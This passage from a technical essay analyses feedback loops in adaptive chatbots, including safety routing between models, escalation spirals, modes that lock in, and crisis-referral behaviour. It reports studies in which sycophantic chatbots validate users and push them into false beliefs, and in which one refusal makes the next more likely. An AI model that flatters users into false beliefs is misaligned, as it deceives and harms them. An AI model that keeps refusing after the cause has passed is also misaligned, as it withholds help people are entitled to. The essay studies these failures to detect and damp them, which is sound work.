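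However, none of them noticed that the system was adapting, so they could have missed flickering too. Schuchert and Holz compared the complete system with two chatbots that didn't adapt, not with a version that lacked the stabilising rules, so their result can't show whether those rules prevented anything. The conversations were also short, averaging 1.24 turns and 73 seconds.

### OpenAI's per-message routing

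The safety routing that OpenAI began testing in ChatGPT in September 2025 is a documented case of switching without a minimum dwell time. Willison (2025) cites an explanation by Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT. If a chat turns to delicate or emotional subjects, ChatGPT can hand it over partway through, either to a reasoning model or to a version of GPT-5 built for such conversations. The system decides this for each message, the switch is temporary, and ChatGPT names the active model if asked. OpenAI had announced earlier that the routing would apply whichever model the user had chosen.

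This kind of routing is memoryless in the sense that it makes a fresh choice on every turn, as the two-mode example does. The router can still take earlier messages into account, since OpenAI described it as using the context of the conversation. ChatGPT's routing would oscillate like the two-mode example if the safer model calmed users enough to return them to the usual model, and the usual model then upset them enough to trigger the switch again.

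Memoryless routing also turns each isolated false alarm into two switches, one to the safer model and one back. False alarms are hard to avoid when the messages a detector looks for are rare. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.05% of messages contain signs of suicidal thoughts or intent, and acknowledges that detecting a useful share of unsafe conversations means accepting some false positives. If a detector caught 90% of those messages and wrongly flagged 0.1% of all others (both rates are invented), about two-thirds of the messages it flagged would be false alarms.

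OpenAI soon changed the routing. According to its *Model Release Notes*, an update on 3 October 2025 made GPT-5 Instant, the faster version of GPT-5, as good as the reasoning version on sensitive conversations. The router then sent these conversations to GPT-5 Instant if the user had selected automatic model choice or a model without reasoning. This probably reduced visible switches for people whose messages already went to GPT-5 Instant, but the router would still have switched someone using GPT-4o to a different model.

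It is unclear whether any routing of this kind still operates. In December 2025, OpenAI announced in its *ChatGPT release notes* that users on the free and Go plans would no longer be switched automatically to a reasoning model. The news site Storyboard18 reported that this also removed the safeguard for sensitive conversations, but the announcement didn't mention that safeguard, and the October update had already stopped sending many of those conversations to a reasoning model. In February 2026, OpenAI retired GPT-4o and both versions of GPT-5 from ChatGPT, so the 2025 routing can't still be running in its original form. As of late 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT* says that ChatGPT switches models automatically when users reach certain usage limits. It doesn't mention routing for sensitive topics, though this doesn't prove that the routing has ended.

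OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes training ChatGPT to use warning signs from earlier in a conversation. It also describes short safety notes that carry relevant facts from one conversation to another for a limited time. A system that uses earlier warning signs is less likely to drop its caution after one neutral message. OpenAI reports the effect on the safety of replies, but not on how often the assistant's manner changes.

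There appear to be no published data showing that ChatGPT's safety routing oscillated, and none showing that it didn't. The October 2025 evaluations measure the quality of replies, and OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) compares versions of the default model. Neither kind of comparison can detect repeated switching within a conversation. (Researchers have measured tone flips in other adaptive chatbots, which the section on damping steering of adjustable strength discusses.)

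The Decoder reported that users had found the router sending harmless emotional or personal prompts to a stricter model. If they were right, the detector was over-sensitive, but testing single prompts can't show whether the mode switches back and forth during a conversation. Showing that would require a record of which model answered each message, grouped by conversation. OpenAI could calculate the switch rate from that record, then hold the model fixed in a random sample of suitable conversations to see whether the router's decisions stopped alternating.

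## Recognising an escalation spiral

Steering can push the closed-loop factor above 1, and so cause an escalation spiral, in two ways. In the first, the system tries to calm the user, the attempt annoys them, and the system responds to the detected annoyance by trying harder, as in the spreadsheet example. In the second, the system goes along with the user's mood or belief and so strengthens it. Users tend to complain in the first case but are often pleased in the second, so a team that watches only for complaints is likely to miss the second.

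### Calming that provokes

The user in the running example cooperates with steering: each unit removes 0.5 points of intensity. Suppose another user has the same persistence, 0.8, but becomes 0.15 points more heated with each unit, so b = −0.15 (again an invented value). The factor for this user is:

0.8 − (−0.15) × k = 0.8 + 0.15k

It exceeds 1 when the gain k is above 1.33. The cooperative user is stable at any gain up to 3.6, so a gain between 1.33 and 3.6 settles that user but makes the other escalate.

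| Controller gain k | Factor, cooperative user | Factor, user who reacts against steering |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no steering) | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.92 |
| 1.6 | 0 | 1.04 |
| 2.4 | −0.4 | 1.16 |
| 3.2 | −0.8 | 1.28 |

At k = 2.4, a reacting user who starts 4 points too heated goes to 4.6, 5.4, 6.2, 7.2 and 8.4. The cooperative user is within 0.1 points of the target by then.

Gains below 1.33 also do harm, but it is harder to see because the score still falls and the steering appears to work. At k = 0.8, the reacting user's deviation halves in about eight turns, compared with three without steering. If failing software also adds 1 point per turn, this user settles 12.5 points above the target, compared with 5 points without steering.

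Averages across users can hide even a fast spiral. If one user in ten reacts against steering and the rest cooperate, the average deviation at k = 2.4 falls from 4 points to 0.8 in five turns, although the users who react against it have reached 8.4. Some of those users will also have left by then, which lowers the average further. A more useful figure is the share of conversations in which the reading and the steering both keep rising.

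Damping doesn't fix a response of the wrong sign. Suppose the system smooths its readings, with a weight of 0.3 on the newest one, and keeps k at 2.4. A reacting user who was on target and then becomes 4 points too heated goes through this sequence:

4, 3.6, 3.6, 3.8, 4.0, 4.4

The early dip occurs because the user recovers on their own before the smoothed reading has caught up and the steering has reached full strength. After that, the intensity grows by about 10% a turn instead of 16%. The limit on k stays at 1.33 however heavy the smoothing, because the smoothed reading eventually catches up with any lasting deviation. A rate limit also delays the steering without changing its direction. A cap on the total steering stops the growth, but it can leave the user at a stable high level, which the next section covers.

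### A back-off rule

A score can rise without the steering causing it. Ordinary logs can't separate a from b here either. A factor of 1.16 at k = 2.4 fits both the reacting user and a user whose distress would more than double each turn without the steering (a = 2.36, b = 0.5). Easing off the steering would help the first user but would be a serious mistake with the second.

A back-off rule looks for the pattern while the conversation is still going. For example, if the system raises the steering on two turns in a row and the next reading is worse both times, it lowers the steering or changes to a different kind. In the spreadsheet dialogue, a different kind would be to drop the sympathy and return to the formula. With the reacting user at k = 2.4, the rule fires at the third heated reading. If the system then turns the steering off, the intensity runs:

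4, 4.6, 5.4, 4.3, 3.4, 2.8

The rule can do harm when a user is getting worse for other reasons, because the readings can be the same. Suppose a cooperative user starts on target at k = 0.8, and then bad news outside the chat adds 3 points per turn. The intensity rises to 3, 4.2 and 4.7, and the rule fires, even though the steering is keeping the intensity near 5. Once the steering stops, the intensity rises to 6.7, 8.4 and 9.7, and continues towards 15.

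As a safeguard, the system can back off for one turn and check the next reading. The reacting user drops from 5.4 to 4.3, while the user with bad news rises from 4.7 to 6.7, so the system can restore the steering for the second user. The trial turn leaves that user about 1.9 points worse off, but most of that difference disappears within two turns. If reading errors are as large as PAIR's arousal errors (a standard deviation of about 2 points), one reading will often show a change in the wrong direction, and the system may need a second trial later in the conversation.

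Random errors alone can also trigger the rule, and will do so in about 23% of ten-turn conversations if the user's true state never changes and the errors are independent. Ignoring small rises reduces these false alarms but delays the response to a real spiral. The user's words can help, since "stop talking to me like that" is better evidence of a reaction against the steering than three rising numbers.

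### How people respond to being steered

It is not known how many users have a negative b, but there is evidence that a well-meant intervention can anger people and that its wording matters. In *Taming toxic talk*, Foote, Kumar and colleagues (2026) recruited 893 Reddit users who had written comments that a community removed and a classifier scored as toxic. They randomly assigned most of these users to talk with a chatbot about their behaviour and the rest to a control group. In the first wave, the chatbot opened by asking why the person had written the removed comment. Of these conversations, 29% included hostility, and several people found the chatbot condescending, including one who asked it, "The actual purpose of this bot is to piss me off, right?"

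For the second wave, the researchers made the chatbot more casual and less focused on the removed comment. It opened with a broader question, either about what makes online conversations productive or about something the person had done online and was not proud of. Hostility fell to 11%, and the share of conversations with some self-reflection rose from 12% to 34%.

The new wording probably explains part of this drop, but the waves also differed in who took part. The researchers had softened the invitation too, and only 9% of the people they contacted accepted it, compared with 20% in the first wave. Those who accepted the vaguer invitation may have been less inclined to quarrel. The chatbots did not measurably change how toxic people's comments were over the following month in either wave, compared with the control groups.

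In the study, the chatbot and user responded to each other, but no controller steered harder as hostility rose. The chatbots usually stayed calm and kept encouraging reflection, and many hostile users gave up. People whose earlier comments were more toxic were more likely to have hostile conversations, so anyone designing a back-off rule should keep in mind that a hostile reply partly reflects who the person is.

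*Polite But Boring?* (Cox, Wester and van Berkel, 2026) isolated the effect of wording on reactance, the resistance people feel when something seems to threaten their freedom to choose. Each of 158 participants imagined planning something unwise, such as a fast-food meal after a diagnosis of high blood pressure, and told a chatbot about the plan. The chatbot then sent one corrective message in a randomly assigned style. In the direct style, it told people what they should and should not do. In the polite style, it made suggestions. In the third, it appeared to let slip a blunt opinion and then softened it.

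| Average rating, 1 to 7 | Direct | Polite | Blunt slip, then softened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | 2.45 | 1.73 | 2.39 |
| Threat to freedom | 2.75 | 2.00 | 2.83 |
| Persuasiveness | 2.62 | 3.44 | 3.00 |

Softening the message after the slip did little to reduce the anger. This matters for a system whose instructions become firmer as the distress score rises, because it may switch from the polite style to the direct one just when the user is least patient. But the ratings were low in every style, the situations were imaginary, and the conversation ended with the corrective message. The experiment therefore shows that wording changes the reaction, but not whether the next turn would have been worse.

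The strongest form of steering is ending the conversation. In *Even GPT Can Reject Me*, Ni and Yang (2025) argue that when a safety rule abruptly cuts off an emotional exchange, the user may feel rejected or ashamed and become less willing to seek help. They base this on attachment theory, research into ruptures between therapists and clients, and reports from users. They propose a gradual ending instead, in which the system would explain its limits early, acknowledge the user's feelings, say in plain language that a rule now applies, offer at least two safe options and plan the next step with the user.

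Ni and Yang present this as an untested hypothesis, and they want trials to check whether the gentler steps prolong high-risk dialogue. A gradual ending may provoke the user less, but if the steering is feeding the escalation, it also gives the spiral more turns to grow.

### Refused referrals in a crisis

The closest turn-by-turn data on crisis messages cover the chatbot's side of the feedback loop. For *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection*, Nepal, Heo and colleagues (2026) ran 2,550 scripted conversations with 17 chatbots. The simulated user disclosed suicidal thoughts and then refused each referral to outside help, up to ten times. The chatbot's first reply included a referral in 99.7% of the conversations.

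After that, the chatbots differed widely. Claude Opus 5.5 almost always stopped recommending outside help after the first refusal, persisting through an average of 0.01 refusals, while Gemini 3.7 Flash persisted through an average of 9.94 of the ten. Persisting keeps provoking the user if referrals are the cause of the escalation, but if the user is getting worse for other reasons, stopping withdraws the referral when they may need it most. The severity of the disclosure made only a modest difference, with chatbots persisting through 1.26 more refusals when the user expressed an intention to act than when they expressed a passive wish to be dead.

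A chatbot that stops making referrals may still be responding to the risk. The four Claude models asked about the user's safety in nearly every reply during the refusals. However, the chatbots that stopped making referrals sooner were also more likely to present themselves as the user's source of support.

Replies rarely changed approach, which is the other option in a back-off rule. Of 8,818 replies that urged the user to seek help, only 2.0% asked what was stopping the user. In *Seeking Late Night Life Lines*, Ajmani, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) surveyed 53 people who had turned to AI during a mental health crisis, and respondents described doing so to avoid stigma or to avoid burdening others. Another referral sends such a person back to what they were avoiding, so asking about the obstacle might help more.

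Neither study shows that repeated referrals make people worse. The user in the audit refused in the same scripted words whatever the chatbot's tone, and the survey relied on people's memories. Nepal and colleagues say it is still an open question how persistent a chatbot should be. Until that is settled, a cautious back-off rule would change how the chatbot replies and keep crisis help available.

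### Steering that follows the user

The second route is a sign error in the system's own behaviour. Suppose an assistant matches the user's agitation, so that k is negative. With k = −0.6, the cooperative user's factor is 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 1.1, and the intensity grows whenever k is below −0.4. It grows faster for users who respond more readily to steering.

Few designers would write such a rule on purpose, but training can produce similar behaviour. People often give better ratings to replies that agree with them, so a model trained on those ratings can become sycophantic, meaning that it tends to validate whatever the user says. Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, simulated what this does to a user who reasons perfectly from the evidence they receive. The user starts out undecided between a true and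 a false answer to one question. Each round has four steps:

1. The user states an opinion, chosen at random in proportion to their current belief. Someone who is 70% sure of an answer states it 70% of the time.
2. The bot privately draws two pieces of evidence. Each has a 60% chance of pointing to the true answer.
3. The bot reports one piece. With probability π it is sycophantic and makes whichever claim best supports the opinion the user just stated, even if it has to invent the evidence. Otherwise it picks a piece at random and reports it honestly.
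4. The user updates their belief by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence.

An unsuspecting user treats every report as an honest random pick, so each one multiplies the odds of the answer it supports by 1.5 (0.6 / 0.4). If the first four reports all support the false answer, the user's belief in it rises from 50% to 60%, 69%, 77% and then 84%. The user also becomes more likely to state that answer, which prompts more support for it. Chandra and colleagues counted a catastrophic spiral when the user became at least 99% sure of the false answer, which takes 12 more reports for the false answer than for the true one.

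The simulation ran 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each level of π, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. Spirals were very rare with an honest bot (π = 0), but the rate was significantly higher even at π = 0.1, and at π = 1 half of all conversations spiralled. At π = 1, no real evidence reaches the user, so the opinions they happen to state early on determine which answer they come to believe.

The researchers also simulated a bot that made random claims instead of sycophantic ones, to separate the effect of flattery from that of falsehood. This bot caused some spirals, but significantly fewer than the sycophantic bot at every level of π above zero. Its false claims did not depend on the user's opinion, so holding a false belief did not make the bot more likely to support it.

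They then tested two remedies, separately and together. One restricted the bot to true evidence. The other told the user exactly how a sycophantic bot chooses its replies, but the user still had to infer how often the bot chose them that way, along with the answer.

| Bot | User | Spirals compared with an honest bot |
|---|---|---|
| Can invent evidence | Unsuspecting | Significantly more from π = 0.1, reaching 50% at π = 1 |
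| True evidence only | Unsuspecting | Fewer than above, but still significantly more from π = 0.1 |
| Can invent evidence | Informed | Far fewer, but significantly more from π = 0.1 to 0.5 |
| True evidence only | Informed | Few, but significantly more from π = 0.2 upwards |

Limiting the bot to true evidence doesn't prevent a spiral, because the bot can still choose which evidence to report. In 48% of rounds, the two pieces of evidence point in opposite directions. When a user states the false answer, a sycophantic bot that reports only true evidence can support that answer 64% of the time, compared with 40% for an honest bot that picks a piece at random. Since 64% is more than half, a run of sycophantic replies tends to push a mistaken user further in the wrong direction.

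Informed users can still spiral because they know the bot's strategy but not which replies it shaped. They can detect a very sycophantic bot because it agrees too often, and from π = 0.6 upwards the spiral rate falls for informed users of the bot that invents evidence. A moderately sycophantic bot is useful often enough that the user keeps learning from it. When the remedies were combined, informed users did worse with the truthful sycophantic bot than with the one that invents evidence, probably because selected facts are harder to detect statistically than invented ones.

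Chandra and colleagues regard the ideal reasoner as an upper limit on how well real people could resist, but this holds only if people get their evidence in the same way. The simulated user has no friends, newspapers or other sources and can't leave before round 100. A careless person who checks a claim elsewhere might therefore do better than the ideal reasoner.

Chat logs show that the elements of the second route occur together in real conversations. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) analysed logs from 19 users with delusional thinking who, by their own or their families' account, had been psychologically harmed by chatbot use. More than 80% of the chatbots' messages had markers of sycophancy. Conversations tended to continue for substantially longer after messages that expressed romantic interest or affection, so a system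 that counts long chats as a success might score some of these spirals as good outcomes. The study had no comparison group of ordinary users, so the 80% figure can't show that sycophancy caused the delusions. The pathway estimates of Mehta and colleagues support influence in both directions, but they can't establish causation either.

A back-off rule triggered by distress would not detect this kind of spiral, because a user who feels validated may register as calm or happy throughout. The system needs a separate measure of whether its agreement depends on the evidence. One test is to give the model the same claim twice, once from a user who believes it and once from a user who doubts it, and compare the answers.

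### When drift stays bounded

Language models don't always stray further from their instructions as a conversation gets longer. In *Drift No More?*, Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025) measured this drift over several turns. At each turn, they compared the model's probabilities for the next words with those of GPT-4.1, the reference model. In one task, a model had to keep rewriting a passage under fixed rules while new requests increasingly conflicted with them. In another, it played a customer with a set goal, such as changing a flight. Drift levelled off in both tasks.

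In the customer task, reminders of the original goal at turns 4 and 7 further reduced the average divergence, by 6% to 12% across three models. A language model judge also rated the replies 3.3 to 3.4 out of 5 with reminders, compared with 2.7 to 2.9 without them.

The evidence that a restoring force pulls drift back is weaker than the evidence that drift stays bounded. Dongre and colleagues fitted a line to the change in divergence from one turn to the next and took a negative slope as evidence of this force. But random variation around a constant level would also produce a negative slope, of about −1, and the slope for LLaMA-3.1-70B was −1.05 without reminders and −1.01 with them. That model's estimated resting level also rose slightly with reminders, from 14.8 to 15.7, although the levels for GPT-4.1 and LLaMA-3.1-8B fell.

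This result is compatible with the sycophancy simulation because the two studies closed different parts of the loop. Dongre and colleagues held the service agent's replies fixed and scripted the conflicting requests, so the model's drift could not influence the other party. They also measured how far a model departed from its instructions, rather than a person's distress or false belief. Their finding is evidence against conversation length alone causing a runaway, but it doesn't rule one out when each side responds to the other. Short tests can also miss slow spirals. At k = 1.6, the reacting user from the start of this section climbs only from 4 to 5.9 in ten turns.

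The reminders arrived at fixed turns whatever the state of the conversation, so a bad reaction to one could not trigger another. If a system instead sends the same reminder whenever a distress score rises, a bad reaction can trigger another reminder.

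## Recognising lock-in of an unwanted mode

Lock-in is harder to see than an escalation spiral, in which the readings keep rising. The user may have been calm for several turns, but a log that shows "careful mode" on every turn looks the same whether or not the caution is still needed. One cause of lock-in is an exit threshold below the user's ordinary level, as in the example at the end of the first section. Four other mechanisms can keep a system locked in even when its threshold looks sensible.

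### The reading includes the mode's own words

Suppose careful mode begins at a score of 6 and ends below 4, and a calm user has a true score that settles at 2 in either mode (all invented figures). On turn three the detector misreads a joke and scores it 7. The assistant switches to careful mode and writes about crisis lines and staying safe. The detector scores the whole exchange, including the assistant's reply, and the crisis wording adds 2.5 points:

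reading = 2 + 2.5 = 4.5

This reading is above the exit threshold of 4, so the mode continues, the assistant writes more crisis wording, and the next reading is 4.5 again. A single false alarm has locked the mode in, because the reading can fall below 4 only if the true score falls below 1.5, and this user's never does.

A more precise detector makes lock-in worse, because random errors in its readings can end the unwanted mode. If the errors have a standard deviation of 1 point, 31% of readings fall below 4 by chance, and the user gets out of the mode after about three turns on average. If the standard deviation is 0.3, the average wait is about 21 turns, which is longer than most conversations.

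Some systems mix the two speakers' text, as Subaharan's mood score and PAIR's second estimate did. But PAIR's readings after the conversation were too low, and a bias in that direction would end careful mode too early. To measure the bias, an engineer can score the same user messages twice, once with the assistant's real replies and once with neutral ones. Deleting the replies is a poorer check, because a user message like "yes, sometimes" means little without the question before it.

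A detector built on a language model may also react to its own earlier scores if they stay in its context. Temkit (2026), in *AMEL*, asked 12 models yes-or-no questions about code, forum comments and meals, either in a fresh conversation or after 5 to 50 earlier questions that mostly had the same answer. The history changed the probability of a "no" by about five percentage points on average, and five earlier answers had as much effect as fifty. The change was about twice as large on items where the model was already undecided.

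Temkit interprets the change as drift towards the earlier verdicts, but under the paper's formula the negative average would mean drift away from them, so the direction needs checking. The effect also nearly disappears under the least favourable assumption about the 7% of replies that the analysis couldn't classify. A change of this size would matter mainly for scores close to a threshold. Temkit's simplest remedy is to use a fresh context for each item, which in a dialogue means hiding the detector's previous scores from it.

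### The trigger stays in the context

A detector that considers earlier messages can keep reacting to the one that started the mode. Suppose it reports the highest score among the user's last eight messages. A false score of 7 on turn three then counts until turn ten, so in a ten-turn conversation the mode never ends, however calm the later messages are. If rewording the old message lowers the reported score, that message is keeping the mode going. Whether the mode should continue depends on whether the original alarm was correct.

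The assistant may also continue in a mode after the system has withdrawn the instruction, because it rereads its own replies (the self-influence that Mehta and colleagues measured). *Old Habits Die Hard* (Simhi, Barez and colleagues, 2026) tested for this carryover in three open models. After a refusal, the next reply was also a refusal about 90% of the time, compared with about 30% after any other reply. At that rate, a run of refusals lasts ten replies on average.

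The researchers took the user's questions from a fixed list, which they had sorted so that neighbouring questions were similar. Two questions in a row may therefore have warranted refusals regardless of the history. The carryover weakened when the researchers shuffled the questions, but either explanation would account for that. Asking the same question once after a refusal and once after an ordinary answer would show whether the earlier refusal makes another more likely.

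*Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) describes errors and stylistic habits that spread from a model's earlier replies into later ones. In ordinary multi-turn chats, replacing all earlier replies with one-sentence summaries often preserved the quality of the answers. An engineer can use the same substitution to test whether old replies are sustaining an unwanted mode. The result doesn't show that a system can safely discard what a user in crisis has said.

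### Anthropic's model fallback

Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* describes a mode that persists by design. Automated classifiers check every request to Claude Opus 5 and Opus 5.5. If a classifier flags a request, for example as higher-risk cybersecurity work, the system reruns it on the less capable Opus 4.8, shows a notice and labels the reply with the model that wrote it. The conversation then stays on that model until the user switches back. Even then, the original request may trigger the fallback again if it is still in the conversation.

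The checks cover everything the model reads, including files and search results, so text that the user never typed can cause the switch. Because the checks respond to the content of requests rather than the user's mood, this example lacks the loop through the user's emotions, but it still shows how a trigger in the context can restore a mode.

Making the switch last is a design choice, and OpenAI chose instead to apply its safety routing per message. A lasting switch avoids flipping between models and keeps the precaution in place if later questions build on the flagged one. However, it also prolongs the effect of false alarms. In a ten-turn conversation, a false alarm on turn three affects one reply under per-message routing and eight under a lasting switch, unless the user intervenes.

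Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* describes the same persistence for another model family, with safeguards that the company calls intentionally broad. Neither page explains why the switch stays in place. But the notice and the model picker show the user which mode is active and how to leave it, whereas the user in the first example cannot tell what would end the crisis mode.

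### An accumulated error keeps steering high

When steering strength is adjustable, a lasting disturbance leaves the user some distance from the target, as the equations showed. Engineers often correct this by also steering against the running total of past deviations, called the integral. As long as any deviation remains, the total grows and the steering strengthens. If the steering is already at its limit, the total keeps growing but can't strengthen it further, and after the user recovers, the total takes many turns to shrink. Engineers call this problem integral windup.

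*From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (2026) calls windup the most frequently documented fault of integral control in buildings. In its example, the heating is off from 22:00 to 06:00, but the controller keeps its 21 °C target and adds up the error all night. After the restart, the accumulated error holds the valve at its limit, and the room stays too warm for a long time. *Constraint-Aware Discrete-Time PID Gain Optimization for Robotic Joint Control Under Actuator Saturation* (2026) treats the same problem in robots as a routine operating condition.

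In a conversational version of the fault, the cooperative user from the running example (a = 0.8, b = 0.5) starts on target. Failing software then adds 3 points per turn for five turns before someone fixes it. The system applies 0.8 units of steering per point of current intensity, plus 0.2 units per point in the running total, up to a maximum of 3 units. The table starts with the last reading that the failing software affects:

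| Turn | Intensity | Running total | Steering requested | Steering applied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 5.7 | 22.4 | 9.0 | 3.0 |
| 7 | 3.0 | 25.4 | 7.5 | 3.0 |
| 8 | 0.9 | 26.3 | 6.0 | 3.0 |
| 9 | −0.8 | 25.6 | 4.5 | 3.0 |
| 10 | −2.1 | 23.4 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 11 | −3.2 | 20.3 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 12 | −3.3 | 17.0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

The user is below the target by turn 9, but the system applies full steering on turns 9 and 10. Without the running total, the same user would be 0.5 points above the target on turn 9 and would never go below it.

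The total shrinks only when readings fall below the target. A distress score with a target of zero can't fall below it, so calm messages leave the total unchanged and the steering stays high for the rest of the conversation. In a log, this lock-in appears as strong steering while the reading is already at or below the target.

Nguyen's activation controller keeps a running total of this kind, but adds up errors across the model's layers, not across turns. The next section covers remedies for windup, along with Subaharan's high-inertia runs.

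### The user stops talking openly

A mode can also discourage the behaviour that would end it. Suppose a system estimates a 20% chance that the user is at risk and leaves careful mode when this falls below 5%. Suppose also that a relaxed message about weekend plans is three times as likely from someone who is not at risk. One such message lowers the estimate to 8%, and a second lowers it to 3%, which ends the mode. A guarded "ok" is equally likely from either kind of user, so the estimate stays at 20% however many the user sends. If careful mode makes the user reply this way, the system therefore stays in it.

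*When the clinician becomes the manager*, a paper on suicide care, describes a related pattern in which patients learn that disclosure leads to surveillance or hospital admission. They stop disclosing but still attend and appear to cooperate. The paper draws on *It is never okay to talk about suicide* (2018), in which 66 therapy clients explained why they had hidden suicidal thoughts. Seventy percent cited fear of practical consequences, mainly involuntary hospitalisation, and nearly half said they would be more open if that threat were smaller. Uncertainty about the consequences can be enough to discourage honesty. In *Exploring Barriers to Crisis Support*, a student hesitates to be honest with a counsellor because "I don't know what she'll do if I tell her".

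Chatbot users may react the same way. A third of the people Ajmani and colleagues surveyed had turned to AI because they feared human judgement, and Ni and Yang cite users who felt they had to "fight with AI to get empathy" when safety responses appeared. But neither source measured how openly people wrote before and after a change of mode. The fear may also be weaker with chatbots, since most can't have anyone admitted to hospital.

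The same silence can also cause the opposite fault, in which careful mode ends while the user is still at risk. This happens when a user hides their distress and the exit rule counts every calm-sounding message as recovery. One way to detect concealment is to ask through a different channel, such as a short rating outside the chat. Psychiatric News' *Half of Patients With Suicidal Thoughts Deny It* describes a study in which nearly 60% of people who had reported suicidal thoughts in an app denied them by telephone less than 24 hours later. Some of those denials may have been true, because suicidal thoughts can change within hours.

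### Two stable states under the same conditions

A system is bistable if it has two stable states under the same conditions, so that its history determines which one it is in. The contaminated reading makes the system bistable. The calm user scores 2 in normal mode and 4.5 in careful mode, and each score keeps the system in its current mode. In the oscillation example, by contrast, neither mode could last.

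Ghosh, Bhattacharya and Chakrabarti (2026), in *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap*, apply the idea to sycophancy. They describe a user's belief by H, the log-odds of a delusional interpretation over an accurate one, so H = 0 means undecided. If the user has no prior leaning, and before any outside evidence arrives, their equation simplifies to:

rate of change of H = g × H − 2r × sinh(H)

Here g (written a in the paper) is the feedback strength, which is how strongly the assistant echoes the user multiplied by how strongly the user responds to flattery. The rate r controls the pull back towards indecision. sinh(H) is close to H when H is small and grows roughly exponentially when H is large.

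Near H = 0, the feedback therefore pushes with a strength of g × H, and the user's doubts pull back with a strength of about 2r × H. If g is below 2r, the user returns to being undecided. If g is above 2r, a small leaning grows until the pull, which increases exponentially, balances the push. This produces two stable beliefs, one on each side of undecided. With r = 0.5 and g = 1.5 (illustrative values), they are at about 84% and 16% confidence in the delusion, so two users who start at 51% and 49% would end up that far apart.

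The full model adds outside evidence, as a steady push towards the accurate view plus random variation. Without the random variation, dislodging the delusional belief takes a push of about 0.33 at g = 1.5 and about 0.90 at g = 2, so increasing the feedback by a third nearly triples the evidence required. Once the push has moved the user to the accurate belief, they stay there even if the push stops. With random variation, a user can also move between the two states by chance.

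Ghosh and colleagues derive these results by assuming that a user's belief changes as if the user were switching between two views, that the assistant's response is proportional to H, and that the evidence varies as white noise. They also choose every parameter value and, in the main text, fit nothing to data. The paper therefore shows that lock-in follows from these assumptions, but not whether g exceeds 2r for any real user and chatbot.

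Ghosh and colleagues propose checking for sycophancy by starting several separate discussions, each close to undecided but with a slightly different leaning, to see whether the bot supplies conflicting evidence. For a system with modes, an engineer can run two conversations with the same calm simulated user, starting one in normal mode and the other in careful mode. If the conversations are still in different modes after many turns, the loop is probably bistable.

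### When a mode should persist

Staying in careful mode after a calm message is not lock-in if the risk remains. In *Digital phenotypes of real‐time suicidal ideation*, 54 people with a recent suicide attempt rated their suicidal thoughts four times a day for 28 days. About a third of the ratings differed from the previous one by at least one standard deviation. *Don't Miss the Moment*, a review of 23 studies, also found substantial variation over time. A sincere calm message may therefore hold true for only a few hours.

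A denial of suicidal thoughts may also be insincere. According to *Why People Conceal Mental Health Problems*, over half of people who died by suicide had denied such thoughts beforehand. A denial is therefore weak evidence of safety, but it isn't a sign of danger either, since most people who deny suicidal thoughts are telling the truth.

Earlier messages also matter because people often disclose distress gradually. *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants* (2026) reports an experiment that gave three assistants the same user messages in different forms. The assistants intervened appropriately in 87.5% of cases when one prompt contained all the messages, but in only 50.0% when the messages arrived over five turns. A system that judges each message afresh could miss a risk that is clear from the whole conversation.

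OpenAI's training on earlier warning signs addresses this problem. The company reports that safe responses improved by 50% in long test conversations about suicide and self-harm. Users showed no meaningful preference between ordinary replies with and without the safety notes, which is some evidence that the notes don't make the model too cautious. But the notes scored 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy, so some contained errors. An error in a note can affect several conversations before the note expires.

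False alarms are the main argument against keeping every alert active for a long time. *User Experience and Early Clinical Outcomes of a Mental Wellness Chatbot* describes a two-week trial in which 10 participants set off a safety alert. A clinician reviewed each transcript within two hours, and none met the threshold for a phone call. The five self-harm alerts concerned things like panic attacks or feeling like a burden, with no suicidal thoughts. An explicit disclosure is a better reason to keep an alert active than an unconfirmed flag like these.

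Chatbots already make some distinction by severity. In Nepal and colleagues' scripted crisis conversations, the user changed the subject to medieval history after the refusals. The chatbots returned to a crisis referral in 53.6% of conversations, and the odds were about ten times higher if the user had disclosed an intention to act than if they had expressed a passive wish to be dead.

Repeating a referral doesn't provide new evidence about the risk. After the subject changed, Gemini 3.7 Flash repeated a referral in 99.3% of conversations but asked about the user's safety in only 0.7% of its replies. GPT-5.6 Luna asked in 90.7% of its replies. The user's answer can help a system decide whether to end careful mode, but asking on nearly every turn may annoy the user or make them guarded.

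To tell justified persistence from lock-in, a team first has to write down what would end the mode. "When the user is safe" is not enough, because the system can't observe safety directly. "Three readings below 4" is specific, but the calm user in the contaminated-reading example can never meet it. The team should start simulated calm users in careful mode, let the assistant write as it normally does in that mode, and count the turns until the mode ends. If it never ends, the exit condition is unreachable and the mode is locked.

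The team also needs to test with simulated users who disclose a serious risk and then send one calm message. If that message ends the mode, the mode is too easy to exit. A later section compares exit rules.

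## Damping steering of adjustable strength

When the strength of steering is adjustable, a designer can damp the feedback loop with a lower gain, smoothing, a dead band, a cap, a rate limit or a protected running total. It makes sense to try them in roughly that order. Each fixes one problem but causes another, usually slower correction. None of them fixes steering that a user reacts against.

The examples keep the invented user with a = 0.8 and b = 0.5 and add another with a = 1.25 and the same b. Without steering, the second user's distress grows by a quarter every turn.

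### Lower gain

Damping keeps the rule steering = k × reading but uses a smaller k. This shrinks swings caused by too much gain or a stale reading, and passes less of the detector's error on to the user. However, it leaves the user further from the target when something keeps upsetting them. If failing software adds 1 point per turn, halving k from 1.6 to 0.8 leaves the first user 1.7 points above the target instead of 1.0.

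A cautious choice is to keep the closed-loop factor at or above zero even for the most responsive users, which requires k to be at most a / b. This limit is 1.6 for the first user and 0.8 for a user twice as responsive.

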